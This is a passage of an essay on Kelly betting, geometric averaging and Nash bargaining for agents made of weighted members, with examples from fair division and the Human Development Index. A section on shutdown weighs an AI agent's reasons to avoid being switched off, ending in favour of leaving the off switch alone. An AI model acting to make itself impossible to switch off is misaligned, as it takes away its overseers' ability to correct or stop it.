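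Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) extended the comparison to gamblers who adjust their bets as they go. If such a gambler's strategy doesn't approach Kelly's in the long run, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's fortune to theirs grows without limit. Breiman also found that, under mild conditions, no other strategy has a shorter expected time to reach a very large target.

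In *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, Finkelstein and Whitley (1981) proved that after any number of rounds, however small, the expected ratio of a rival's fortune to the Kelly bettor's is at most one. In Harwood's game, for example, a gambler who stakes everything on the first toss has twice the Kelly bettor's wealth after heads and nothing after tails, so the expected ratio is exactly one.

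### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the mathematics but denied that it tells people how to bet. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he gave a counterexample in which utility is a power of wealth. Suppose a gambler's utility is the square root of wealth. In Harwood's game, this gambler maximises expected utility by staking 9/10 of their wealth on every toss, however many remain. If heads and tails come up equally often, their wealth ends where it started, and a Kelly bettor will almost certainly finish far ahead. But the few long runs of heads are so lucrative that, after 100 tosses, the square-root gambler's expected utility is about 150,000 times what it would be with Kelly betting. For a more cautious gambler, whose utility is −1/wealth, even Kelly betting is too risky, and the best stake is only about 16 per cent.

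In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), Samuelson conceded that the Kelly bettor's chance of beating him approaches certainty as the number of plays grows. He still preferred to act on his own taste for risk. Kelly had anticipated part of this objection when he remarked that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

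Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, concedes that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct but argues that Kelly betting is valuable in practice. In his simulation, an investor starts with $1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 per cent of the stake. Over 1,000 runs, the Kelly bettor's median final wealth was $17,269, and 166 runs ended above $100,000. But 130 runs ended at or below $1,000, and the worst ended with $18. Ziemba also quotes Harry Markowitz, who pioneered modern portfolio theory. Markowitz thought it fair to say that a strategy that eventually gets ahead for good "does better" in the long run, but added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not follow it.

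Peters (2011), in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, replies that the logarithm measures how fast wealth grows when gains and losses multiply, and is not a matter of taste. He argues that this growth rate matters because a gambler cannot go back in time to undo a ruinous loss. This explains why someone who wants growth should use logarithms, but Samuelson's gamblers want something else. The growth theorem shows what they will probably give up, but not that they are wrong to give it up.

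### Possible selves as members

Garrabrant acknowledges that the long-run argument weakens when few rounds are left. Another argument, that each of a gambler's possible future selves owns a share of the gambler's wealth, applies even to a single bet. If a gambler with $100 can bet at even odds on a coin that has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads, $40 belongs to the future self who will see tails. Staking the whole $100 on heads would take that share without permission, so the gambler stakes only the Kelly amount, $20.

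A bettor of this kind acts the same way alone or as part of a group. Suppose a friend with another $100 gives tails a 90 per cent probability, and so bets $80 on tails. Together they have a net bet of $60 on tails. A single person with $200 who averaged their beliefs would give tails 65 per cent and make the same bet.

Garrabrant applies the idea to someone who is two-thirds committed to doing good and one-third to playing video games. This person might be in any of five situations, where an hour of good work achieves one, two, three, four and five units of good respectively. If a single member wants to play and counts its total time across all five situations, the best plan is to play all the time in the first two situations and not at all in the others. But if the wish to play in each situation is a separate member, the best plan is to play all the time in the first situation, half the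 time in the second, a third in the third, a quarter in the fourth and a fifth in the last. Garrabrant prefers this second plan, because someone who wants to play now gets no satisfaction from a plan to play in another situation that never arose.

The Kelly rule splits every member in this way, which extends the guarantee from actual members to possible ones. The consent argument is harder to make for possible members. Carol and Dan both exist, so either can refuse a deal, but before a coin lands only one person can consent, and that person may be glad to take the risk for both of their future selves. Garrabrant's argument works only if we accept that the possible selves have property rights.

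### From wealth to utility

Harwood uses the growth theorem to argue for maximising the geometric average of utility itself. The argument is that people who maximise expected utility will almost certainly end up with less utility if they gamble often enough. That would follow if utility grew by reinvestment, as a gambler's bankroll does.

Kelly gave a case where it doesn't. Suppose the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and with probability one he will get ahead of anyone who divides the dollar differently. In Harwood's coin game, betting the full dollar for 100 weeks would bring an average profit of $450, while betting 45 cents each time would bring about $200. Losing one week's dollar doesn't affect the next week's. Harwood makes the same distinction between gains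 that add up and gains that compound, and people seem to respond to it. In the experiment in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), people's choices were close to those of a logarithmic utility function when gains compounded and moved close to those of a linear one when gains added up.

Some members' gains do compound, since a member that wants money can invest what it has. But in the earlier example, painting this week does not give the member that wants hours of painting more hours next week.

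Wealth also has a natural zero, at which a gambler has nothing left to bet. Utility has no natural zero, and moving its zero can greatly change the stake the Kelly rule recommends. Suppose a gambler's utility equals their wealth, measured in multiples of what they started with. Adding 1 to this utility in every outcome does not change their preferences, but the rule now maximises (2 + 10*f*)(2 − *f*), and the recommended stake doubles from 9/20 to 9/10. If we add 1.25 instead, the rule recommends staking everything. To apply Kelly's warning against ruin to a member's utility, we would need a reason to think that the member's disagreement point is like an empty bankroll.

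Averaging utilities geometrically can even undermine the consent argument. Harwood describes a case from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which 1,000 people will die unless someone acts. One option is certain to save one person, chosen at random. The other has a 1 per cent chance of saving all 1,000. Each person's chance of survival is 0.1 per cent under the first option and 1 per cent under the second, so anyone who wants to live would vote for the second. But the geometric average of the number of lives saved is 1 under the first option and 0 under the second, so geometric averaging selects the first. Harwood calls this an important criticism. The expected-gains rule, with each person as a member, selects the second option.

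### Is shutdown like bankruptcy?

A bankrupt gambler cannot recover because they have nothing left to stake, but whoever shut an agent down may switch it on again.

Suppose an agent plans to work for 100 weeks, and each week of work gives every member one unit of gain. Each week there is a 1 per cent chance that someone presses the button before work starts. If a press stops the agent for only that week, each member's expected gain is 99 units instead of 100. If the first press stops it permanently, the expected gain is about 63 units. Repetition therefore makes the risk of permanent shutdown much more serious, as the survival argument implies, but the loss is still finite.

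Taken literally, the Kelly rule scores both plans at zero, because even with one-week stops there is a 1 in 10^200 chance that someone presses the button every week and the members get nothing. If the agent has already worked for one week and the members count that week's unit, neither plan scores zero. So the infinite penalty can depend on when the counting starts, even though that doesn't affect the weeks ahead.

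Once no member can end up with zero, a short stop does little harm even under the Kelly rule. Harwood shows that the geometric and ordinary averages nearly agree when the possible gains and losses are small compared with the total. If a member is due 100 units and has a 1 per cent chance of losing one of them, the ordinary average falls by 0.01 per cent and the geometric average by 0.01005 per cent.

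Even permanent shutdown need not take away what the members already have. A gambler who keeps staking everything loses all their earlier winnings on the last bet, but an agent switched off in week 40 has still done 39 weeks of work. For its members, shutdown is more like losing a job than going bankrupt. It is closer to bankruptcy if the agent is building up money or other compounding resources that it would lose at shutdown, or if a member cares only about the agent still running at the end.

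Bankruptcy is also less serious for people who share their losses. Harwood imagines a large society in which everyone takes a gamble that multiplies their utility by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The geometric average is about 0.95, so someone who maximised it would refuse. If the winners pass half their gains to the losers, the multipliers become 1.25 and 0.85, the geometric average rises to 1.03, and the gamble becomes acceptable. Similarly, if an AI system runs as many copies and its members care about the total work done, switching off one copy removes only a share of that work.

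The Kelly argument therefore gives an agent good reason to hold back some of its members' money, or of any other resource that compounds, from an uncertain bet, and reason to take repeated exposure to permanent shutdown seriously. But other gains can outweigh that risk, which lowers each member's expected total by about 37 units in the 100-week example. If people trusted the agent with twice as much useful work because it left its off switch alone, each member would expect about 126 units despite the risk of permanent shutdown, compared with 100 from an agent that had made itself impossible to switch off.

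## Objections to an infinite penalty, and ways to soften it

Most people would accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything if avoiding it cost them nearly all they had. An agent that follows the Kelly rule, which averages geometrically over outcomes as well as members, would pay that much to avoid it. Critics see this as a reason to reject the rule. Several changes make the rule less extreme, but each removes something the rule's supporters wanted. Most of the objections do not apply to the expected-gains rule, under which a small risk of a zero lowers an option's value only slightly.

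### Extinction at any odds

Harwood defends geometric averaging but also describes some of its worst results. In one thought experiment, a wizard offers a planet of one million people a gamble that doubles the population with probability *p* and otherwise drives it extinct. Maximising the population's ordinary expectation means accepting if *p* is above one half. The geometric expectation is (2 million)^*p* × 0^(1−*p*), which is zero unless the planet is certain to survive. Near even odds, Harwood finds the geometric answer more natural, since few people would accept a 49 per cent chance of extinction for a 51 per cent chance of a second populated Earth.

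A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of extinction scores zero, as does one with a 99 per cent chance, so the agent is indifferent between them. Harwood calls this indifference deeply unintuitive.

Harwood's repair, like Garrabrant's in the weather example, replaces the zero with a small fraction ε of the population and then lets ε shrink. Suppose one gamble has a probability *p* of extinction and otherwise multiplies the population by *a*, while another has a probability *q* and otherwise multiplies it by *b*. The ratio of their geometric expectations is

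$$\frac{a^{1-p}\,\varepsilon^{p}}{b^{1-q}\,\varepsilon^{q}}=\frac{a^{1-p}}{b^{1-q}}\;\varepsilon^{\,p-q}.$$

If *p* is larger than *q*, the ratio shrinks to zero, and if *p* is smaller, it grows without limit. This *limit rule* therefore picks the gamble with the lowest chance of extinction, and the sizes of *a* and *b* matter only for breaking ties. It correctly ranks a 1 per cent risk of extinction above a 99 per cent risk.

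The drawback of an infinite penalty is that the agent puts minimising the chance of a zero before everything else. Harwood imagines a choice between a sure fall to 0.1 per cent of the current population and a gamble with a 10^−100000 chance of extinction, which is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 332,000 times in a row. The agent chooses the sure fall, with or without the limit rule, however large the population could grow if the gamble succeeded. It would accept any loss short of extinction to reduce the risk of extinction by any amount.

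### A loss that is almost certain

These choices violate the continuity axiom, which implies that the gamble would be as good as the sure fall if the chance of extinction were some small enough number. As Harwood explains, agents that violate the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms may accept a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off. Violating continuity can make such a loss arbitrarily close to certain, but never certain.

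The Kelly rule ranks a sure gain of a millionth for each member above a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of a zero. A trader could therefore charge the agent everything except that millionth to remove the risk. In all but one case in a trillion, the agent would give up almost everything for nothing useful. The deal isn't a guaranteed loss, though, because in the remaining case the trader saves the agent from a zero.

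People disagree about whether it is irrational to accept a loss to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a zero. Someone who thinks a zero is incomparably worse than any other outcome can compare the loss to an insurance premium, which isn't a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down. A critic may reply that the chance is too small to justify the loss, but that reply assumes the continuity axiom. The trade may vividly illustrate why people like the axiom, but it doesn't independently prove it.

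Harwood defends the penalty by arguing that ordinary expected utility is just as extreme about tiny chances of enormous gains. In a *Pascal's mugging*, someone asks for a payment now and offers a minuscule chance of a huge reward. Suppose the payment is a tenth of an agent's current utility and the chance of winning is 1 per cent. An ordinary maximiser accepts if the prize is more than 9.9 times its current utility. On Harwood's formula, a geometric maximiser accepts only if the prize is more than about 34,000 times its current utility. If the payment is half the agent's utility, the thresholds rise to 49.5 times and about 6 × 10^29 times, respectively. If the payment is everything the agent has, a geometric maximiser refuses however large the prize is.

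Harwood finds the two kinds of extremism equally absurd. An ordinary maximiser can limit the problem by putting a ceiling on utility, but Harwood points out that an agent far enough below the ceiling will still accept a very small chance of getting near it. A geometric maximiser can similarly put a floor under the utility of the worst outcome, which makes the penalty finite.

Uncertainty about ordinary events makes the problem worse. A careful agent assigns almost nothing a probability of exactly zero, because no later evidence could raise a probability of zero. Every option therefore has some chance of leaving a subagent with nothing. Under the Kelly rule, every option then scores zero, and the agent has no preference among them.

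The limit rule gives the agent preferences again, but they are rather strange. The agent compares gains only when two options carry exactly the same risk of a zero, which real options almost never do. Suppose one job would gain each member 600 and another would gain each member 6. The agent takes the second if doing so lowers the risk of a zero from 1 per cent to 0.9999999 per cent.

This behaviour is at least consistent. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) restates Hausner's 1954 theorem about agents that give up continuity. Such an agent still maximises expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists in dictionary order, looking at the second number only if the first numbers are equal.

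For the limit rule with a single member, we can give a zero outcome the pair (−1, 0) and an outcome with gain *g* the pair (0, ln *g*). The first number in the expected pair is then minus the probability of a zero, and the second is the probability-weighted sum of the logarithms of the other gains. The second number represents everything the agent wants apart from avoiding zeros, but the agent rarely uses it.

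### People the choice does not affect

In the earlier choice between saving one person out of 1,000 for certain and a 1 per cent chance of saving them all, geometric averaging favoured the certain rescue. Harwood then adds a million people who live on the same planet and are in no danger. Counting everyone alive afterwards, the certain rescue scores 1,000,001, and the gamble scores

$$1{,}001{,}000^{0.01}\times 1{,}000{,}000^{0.99}\approx 1{,}000{,}010.$$

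The gamble now wins, although nothing has changed for the people in danger. Twenty-seven bystanders would be enough to reverse the choice.

An ordinary expectation cannot reverse in this way, because adding a million to every outcome adds a million to every average. This property is called *background independence*, and Harwood uses the example of a starship captain to show that the geometric expectation lacks it. Two fleets of one million people each have lost contact. In the captain's fleet, 500,000 people are in danger. The captain can save 40,000 of them for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of saving all 500,000. If the other fleet has perished, the certain rescue has a geometric expectation of 540,000 survivors and the gamble about 536,000. If the other fleet is intact, the figures are 1,540,000 and about 1,544,000. The captain's decision therefore depends on the fate of people hundreds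 of light years away whom the captain cannot affect.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar complaint about the view that we should maximise average welfare. On that view, whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, but research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to that decision.

Harwood replies that the background sometimes matters. A conservationist protecting a colony of rare parrots might reasonably take more risks after learning of a second large colony. The deaths of 100 people also seem worse if they are the last 100 people alive. These cases are persuasive about extinction, where the survival of the group has a value of its own. They give less support to the idea that the existence of bystanders should determine how the captain treats the people in danger.

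A composite agent can stop bystanders from affecting its choice by subtracting each member's disagreement utility, which is what that member gets without an agreement. Bystanders who will live whatever the members agree are already counted in that utility, so the subtraction removes them. But the million bystanders softened the Kelly rule only by keeping every outcome far from zero. Once we count only the lives saved, the gamble has a 99 per cent chance of saving nobody, and the rule chooses the certain rescue again.

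### Counting risk twice

Another objection applies even to an agent with a single member. In the earlier drinks example, utilities of 10 for coffee, 5 for tea and 0 for water meant that someone was indifferent between tea and a coin toss between coffee and water. If we treat water as the zero point and apply the Kelly rule, tea scores 5 and the toss scores 10^0.5 × 0^0.5, which is zero. The rule therefore ranks tea above the toss, although the utilities were chosen to represent indifference between them.

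A person's utility function already reflects their attitude to risk, so taking a geometric average over outcomes adds more caution. Critics argue that utility, as they use the term, is by definition the quantity whose ordinary expectation an agent maximises, so it makes no sense to maximise a different average of it.

Harwood uses "utility" differently, to mean how good an outcome is. Two people can agree on how good every sure outcome is and still disagree about gambles, because one takes the arithmetic mean of those values and the other takes the geometric mean. On this view, calling the second person's utility function logarithmic would be misleading, because both people assign the same values to sure outcomes.

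That reply is coherent, but it requires a measure of goodness that does not come from choices among lotteries. We can get one for lives or money by counting. For the members of a composite agent, Nash's framework provides only preferences over lotteries, which the expected-gains rule respects when there is just one member.

### Floors and offsets

A floor replaces any gain smaller than some amount ε with ε itself. If running is worth 6 to the composite agent and shutdown counts as ε, a 1 per cent chance of shutdown has a score of 6^0.99 × ε^0.01. To remove that risk, the agent would give up a share of its output equal to

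$$1-\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{6}\right)^{0.01}.$$

| Value given to shutdown | Output worth giving up to remove a 1% risk |
|---|---|
| 10^−12 | 25% |
| 10^−6 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 2% |

With an ordinary expectation and a value of zero for shutdown, the answer would be 1 per cent. Lowering the floor increases the agent's aversion slowly, because only the floor's logarithm matters. Making the floor a million times lower reduces the remaining score by about another 13 per cent.

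A floor can therefore soften the penalty more than people want. On the wizard's planet, suppose we count extinction as leaving one survivor out of a million. A 50 per cent chance of extinction, with the population otherwise staying at a million, is then as good as a certain fall to 1,000. That is a large risk to run, even to prevent a terrible loss. To lower the acceptable risk to 3 per cent, we would have to count extinction as leaving 10^−100 of the population. No fact about the planet justifies that particular number, so in practice someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and calculate the floor from that.

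A floor also makes the agent ignore differences below it. If ε is 0.001, the agent is indifferent between a member gaining 0.0005 and gaining nothing. If the floor applies to losses as well, the agent is also indifferent to how far a member falls below its disagreement point.

An *offset* avoids this by adding a constant *c* to every gain instead of replacing the small ones. Since

$$u_i-d_i+c=u_i-(d_i-c),$$

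adding an offset is the same as lowering the member's disagreement point by *c*. The members' preferences stay the same, and an outcome that used to be a zero now counts as a gain. Offsets have to be large enough to cover the worst outcome, though. If a member might end up 5 below its disagreement point, an offset of 3 still leaves a negative number, which a geometric average cannot handle in general.

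A larger offset makes a product behave more like a sum. For two members with gains $g_1$ and $g_2$,

$$(g_1+c)(g_2+c)=c^2+c\,(g_1+g_2)+g_1g_2.$$

When *c* is large, the total gain in the middle term dominates, and the product in the last term matters only when totals are nearly equal. In Nash's barter example, the agreed deal gave gains of 12 and 5, while another possible deal gave 18 and left Jack with 0. With an offset of *c*, the second deal scores higher only when *c* exceeds 60.

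If only one member gets an offset, that member's bargaining position weakens. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the painting member can count on four of the twelve free hours even without an agreement. Maximising the Nash product then gives it eight hours. If we add 12 to its gains and leave the music member's alone, the rule maximises (*x* + 8)(12 − *x*), and the painting member gets only two hours, fewer than the four it would have without a deal. A designer who offsets only one member's gains has to add a separate rule that no member may fall below its real disagreement point.

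### Dividing the furniture

The fair-division website Spliddit adopted Caragiannis and colleagues' product rule for dividing goods in May 2016, after a user complained about the previous algorithm. In the site's demonstration, he had found that it divided five equally valued goods among three people as three, one and one. The product rule gives them two, two and one, since 2 × 2 × 1 is larger than 3 × 1 × 1.

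When no division gives everyone something, the method first maximizes the number of people who get something. Caragiannis and colleagues consider this case very unlikely in practice, but they handle it carefully because it could otherwise invalidate their main theorem, which guarantees envy-freeness up to one good.

The proof shows why counting people first works. Suppose Ann is left out and still envies Ben after we remove a good that he values. Ben's bundle must then contain another good that Ann wants. She could take it, and Ben would still have the first good. One more person would then have something, but we assumed that number was already as large as possible.

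This repair keeps the strong aversion to zeros and only settles what to do when some are unavoidable. Like Harwood's limit rule, it gives one consideration absolute priority, in this case the number of members who gain anything. If a composite agent with six members cannot satisfy them all, the method ranks a gain of 0.001 for five of them above a gain of 1,000 for four. It also ignores the members' weights when counting them. These are minor problems when dividing furniture, and the results there seem to have been good. Caragiannis and colleagues tested the method on 1,281 real divisions from the site, comparing each person's bundle with the *maximin share*, which is the most that person could secure by sorting the goods into bundles and choosing last. In more than 95 per cent of cases everyone got at least that much, and nobody in any case got less than three quarters of it.

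There is also a theoretical reason not to replace the product with something softer. An earlier result established that maximizing the product is the only welfarist rule (one that ranks divisions by people's utilities alone) that guarantees envy-freeness up to one good. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that this still holds if any fixed number of goods can be removed before checking for envy.

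Adding an offset to each utility can break the guarantee. For example, Ann and Ben divide ten identical goods, which Ann values at 1 each and Ben at 0.01 each. The product rule gives them five each. With an offset of 1 added to both utilities, the product is 11 × 1 = 11 if Ann gets all ten goods and 10 × 1.01 = 10.1 if she gets nine. The rule therefore gives her everything, and Ben would still envy her if we removed nine of her goods. An offset, like a floor, is an amount in particular units, so the result now depends on the scale of each person's utilities. Spliddit puts everyone on the same scale by asking each user to divide 1,000 points among the goods. A composite agent would need an equivalent convention for an offset of 1 to have a definite meaning.

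### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme's Human Development Index compares countries by combining life expectancy, schooling and income, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The index used the arithmetic mean of the three until 2010 and has used the geometric mean since (Anand 2018, *Recasting Human Development Measures*). After the change, a country could no longer fully make up for poor health with high income.

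A zero on any scale would also give a country a zero overall. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set out where each scale begins. Life expectancy starts at 20 years, because no country in the twentieth century had a lower one. Schooling starts at 0 years, because societies can survive without formal education. Income starts at $100 a head, which allows for the farming and household production that official figures miss in very poor economies. In effect, UNDP has put its disagreement points where it expects no country to be. Benin, for example, scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean of these scores is 0.515, close to the arithmetic mean of 0.525.

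Countries near the bottom of a scale are a different matter. Zimbabwe came last in 2010, with an index of 0.14. According to *New HDI 2010*, the income scale then started at $163, the lowest figure observed anywhere since 1980, and Zimbabwe's income was only slightly higher. In *How can Zimbabwe avoid having the world's worst Human Development Index?*, Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, calculated what it would take to catch up with the next country, the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Zimbabwe could raise its life expectancy from 47 to 154 years, its schooling from about 8 years to 41, or its income to $240 a head.

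Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, expressed the same problem in money. In Zimbabwe, 51 cents of extra annual income per person would make up for the loss of a year of life expectancy, compared with about $9,000 in the richest countries. Ravallion found that the lower values in poor countries were mainly due to the switch to the geometric mean, though different starting points for the scales would have reduced the effect.

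The starting point of the income scale strongly affects the overall index here. If Zimbabwe's income was about $176 a head, it scored roughly 0.01 on the 2010 income scale. Starting that scale at $100, with the same maximum, would have raised the score to about 0.08 and nearly doubled the country's overall index.

Ravallion also argued, in NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), that the new formula considerably lowered the scores of the least developed countries, many of them in sub-Saharan Africa. He proposed a different index in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). Anand calls Ravallion's criticism compelling. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that Ravallion's index makes more sensible trade-offs than the UN index but ranks countries less sensibly.

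A composite agent would behave in much the same way. If one member gains 0.01 and another gains 10, with equal weights, raising the first gain to 0.02 is worth as much as raising the second to 20. Shifting the zero point slightly so that no outcome reaches it prevents a veto, but a member close to its disagreement point can still dominate the decision. This also applies to the expected-gains rule.

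UNDP also publishes a version of the index that accounts for inequality within each country. This version uses a geometric mean over people, and some adults have never been to school, so UNDP adds one year of schooling to everyone before measuring inequality. Suppose half a country's adults have no schooling and half have eight years. With the extra year, the geometric mean is 3 and the arithmetic mean is 5, so the index marks education down by 40 per cent. One year is a convenient amount to add, but adding a tenth of a year would raise the reduction to 78 per cent, and adding nothing would raise it to 100 per cent.

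### The case for a weighted sum

Some critics think adjusting the product is a waste of effort. They take Harsanyi's theorem to show that a rational group's preferences must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities. They accept that a Nash product may be a good way to settle disputes, as voting is, but deny that its results are the group's preferences. They would have the members bargain once over the weights and then maximise that weighted sum together. If one member then does badly and the others can compensate it, everyone can end up better off than under a product.

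Defenders of the product agree that the members should maximise a sum if they can transfer utility to each other at a fixed rate, but doubt that such transfers are usually possible. For example, a couple choosing where to spend the rest of their lives may have nothing large enough to offer each other in compensation.

They also argue that some members would refuse to join a group that maximised a sum. Suppose one AI system wants at least 60 per cent of a stock of metal turned into paperclips, and another wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Neither values a smaller share. They could fight over the metal or merge into one system. With equal weights on their utilities, the merged system would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the chances were 51 per cent and 49 per cent. The system with the less likely goal would have no reason to agree, because it would gain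 nothing from the merger. Both might agree to a merged system that chose between the goals by a coin toss, but a maximiser of a weighted sum never prefers a toss to both of its outcomes.

Critics reply that the two systems can toss the coin first and then build an ordinary maximiser for the winner's goal. Each gets the same chance as before, and the new system breaks no axioms. This works if the loser cannot back out after the toss.

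The two sides are closer than they seem, because if the members can use lotteries, any plan that maximises the product of their expected gains also maximises some weighted sum of those gains. With the earlier figures, the plan that Garrabrant's couple chose gave Alice an expected utility of 2.2 and Bob 8.2. If the couple count each unit of Alice's utility as 8.2/2.2, or about 3.7, units of Bob's and maximise the sum, they also choose California first and Atlanta as the fallback. They still prefer Atlanta to Boston after the job falls through, so no trader can charge them a penny to switch.

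Harsanyi's theorem does not determine a group's weights, and the product is one way to set them. The remaining disagreement is over whether to keep those weights when new options appear. Suppose the couple, now bound for Atlanta, gets an unexpected offer that would give Bob 20 and Alice nothing. With Alice's utility counted 3.7 times, Atlanta scores about 12 and the offer scores 20, so a couple that kept its old weights would accept. A couple that applied the expected-gains rule to the new choice would reject the offer or, if they could draw lots, give it a 47 per cent chance and otherwise go to Atlanta.

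## Where to place the disagreement point

Both sides of that dispute take each member's disagreement utility as given. But moving it changes which outcomes count as zeros, as an offset does, so a product rule's aversion to a particular outcome depends on where we set the disagreement utility. There are several proposals for where to set it.

The earlier example of a painting member and a music member dividing twelve hours shows how much the choice matters. If they would get $d_1$ and $d_2$ hours without an agreement, and the painting member has weight *w*, the Nash product gives it

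$$d_1 + w\,(12 - d_1 - d_2)$$

hours, which is what it would have had anyway plus its share of the rest. With equal weights, the painting member gets half an hour more for each hour we add to its own disagreement utility, and also for each hour we take off the other member's.

The first of these effects is general. Raising a member's disagreement utility never leaves that member worse off, as long as some agreement still benefits everyone. The change shrinks the member's gain from any given option, so an extra unit of utility increases that gain, and therefore the product, by a larger percentage.

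### Bargaining as a metaphor

If a firm and a union fail to agree, there is usually a definite outcome, such as a strike, but there may be no such outcome when the subagents inside a single agent fail to agree.

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat the moral theories a person is unsure about as bargainers, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. The person chooses the option with the largest product of expected gains, with the weights as exponents. Rescaling a theory's utility function does not affect the choice, so the method does not require comparing units of value across theories. Splitting a theory into two identical copies does not affect the choice either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original one.

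Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the bargaining between moral theories "only metaphorical" and see no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They look for a disagreement point that makes the model give good advice. That makes it hard to use the model as evidence about which outcomes an agent should avoid, since we may have picked the disagreement point because we liked the results.

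For some agents, the way decisions are made determines the disagreement point. If John and David can each veto a change of pizza topping, they keep the topping they have when they fail to agree.

### The worst outcome on offer

One candidate is the *anti-utopia point*, which gives each member the utility of its own worst available option. We can calculate it from the members' preferences and the list of options, and no option puts any member below it. Usually no single option is the worst for everyone, so no available option would produce this point.

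Garrabrant's couple is choosing between Atlanta, worth 3 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and Boston, worth 2 to each. With the disagreement point at zero, Boston has the higher product, 4 to Atlanta's 3. The anti-utopia point is 2 for Alice and 1 for Bob. Measured from that point, Atlanta gives Alice a gain of 1 and Bob 0, while Boston gives Alice 0 and Bob 1. Both cities are now zero outcomes, and the best the couple can do is toss a coin between them.

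This is an instance of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Proposition 1. Suppose two members disagree about options *A* and *B*, the first prefers *A*, and the agent picks *A* with probability λ. The first member then gains a fraction λ of the difference in value it assigns to the two options, and the second gains a fraction 1 − λ of its own difference. The product has the same form as when Carol and Dan divide $100, so it is largest when λ equals the first member's weight, however strongly each member prefers its option. The solution is therefore the same as drawing a member at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and letting it choose.

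Adding a third option can produce a compromise. Suppose each member's favourite is worth 1 to that member and 0 to the other, and a middle option is worth 0.7 to both. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the middle option wins outright for any weights between 0.3 and 0.7.

The main difficulty is that the anti-utopia point moves when the list of options changes. In one of their examples, Abdullah awards a charitable grant and is torn between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. They value three of the applications as follows:

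| | All creatures | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to the poor | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |

With equal weights, the first theory's zero is 10 and the second's is 0. Eradicating the disease scores 5 × 9 = 45 and cash transfers score 0. A fourth applicant then proposes injecting rats with random chemicals to try to cure migraine, which is worth −50 on the first theory and 0 on the second. Abdullah would never fund this, but the proposal lowers the first theory's zero to −50. Cash transfers now score 60 × 10 = 600 and the disease project scores 65 × 9 = 585, so he switches to cash transfers.

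As a remedy, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for each member's worst outcome only among the Pareto-optimal options. That excludes the rat experiments, but it does not help when the new option is Pareto-optimal and still has no real chance of winning.

It also seems odd to count a member's worst option as zero when that option is very good. A member choosing between the two best meals of its life would count the second-best as zero.

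### Drawing a member by lot

If Proposition 1 leads back to a lottery in simple cases, we could use the lottery as the disagreement point. The *random dictator point* gives each member what it would expect if the agent drew one member at random, by weight, and did whatever that member liked best. An agent could run this lottery, and it gives every member some chance of getting its way.

With only two options, though, the lottery is already Pareto-optimal. Alice and Bob would expect 2.5 and 1.5 from it, and neither could do better without the other doing worse. The lottery is therefore the only agreement both would accept, and it scores zero because neither gains from it.

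The random dictator point can also count a member's weight twice, once in the lottery and again in the exponent. Suppose the first member has a weight of 0.8 in the example with the compromise worth 0.7. With the anti-utopia point as the disagreement point, the Nash product gives the first member an expected utility of 0.80 and the second 0.47. With the random dictator point, it gives them 0.89 and 0.25. Keeping the weighted lottery but using equal exponents gives them 0.86 and 0.33.

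A smaller problem is that a member may be indifferent between several favourites. If another member cares which one the first picks, the lottery has no definite value for that other member without a tie-breaking rule.

### Doing nothing

A third possibility is to fix the zero from outside, for instance at the result of doing nothing. Adding a hopeless grant application would not move this zero, and it has some factual basis for agents like John and David.

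However, it can give a minor member far too much influence. For example, an agent might have two plans for rescuing 1,001 people who will die if it does nothing. One member, with a weight of 99/100, cares only about saving lives, and the other cares only about using a new boat. Plan A saves all 1,001 people without the new boat, and plan B saves 1,000 with it. Plan A scores zero because it gives the second member nothing. Mixing the plans does not help either, because each percentage point of probability moved from plan B to plan A cuts the second member's gain by 1 per cent and raises the first member's by only 0.001 per cent. The agent therefore chooses plan B for certain and lets one person die.

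With the anti-utopia point as the zero, the same agent would choose plan A with a probability of 99 per cent. The first member's weight is unchanged, but it now compares the plans with saving 1,000 people rather than with saving nobody. Compared with saving nobody, the difference between the plans looked tiny.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition. If the first member prefers *A* and the second prefers *B*, the second gets its way completely when

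$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} > \frac{u_1(A)-u_1(B)}{u_1(B)-d_1}\cdot\frac{u_2(B)-d_2}{u_2(B)-u_2(A)}.$$

In the rescue case, the left side is 1/99 and the right side is 1/1,000. They discuss this as *fanaticism*, the worry that a theory could dictate a person's choice even when that person has very little confidence in it. They still find Nash bargaining somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than a weighted sum. A theory can dominate a sum just by assigning enormous stakes, but that has no effect on the Nash product.

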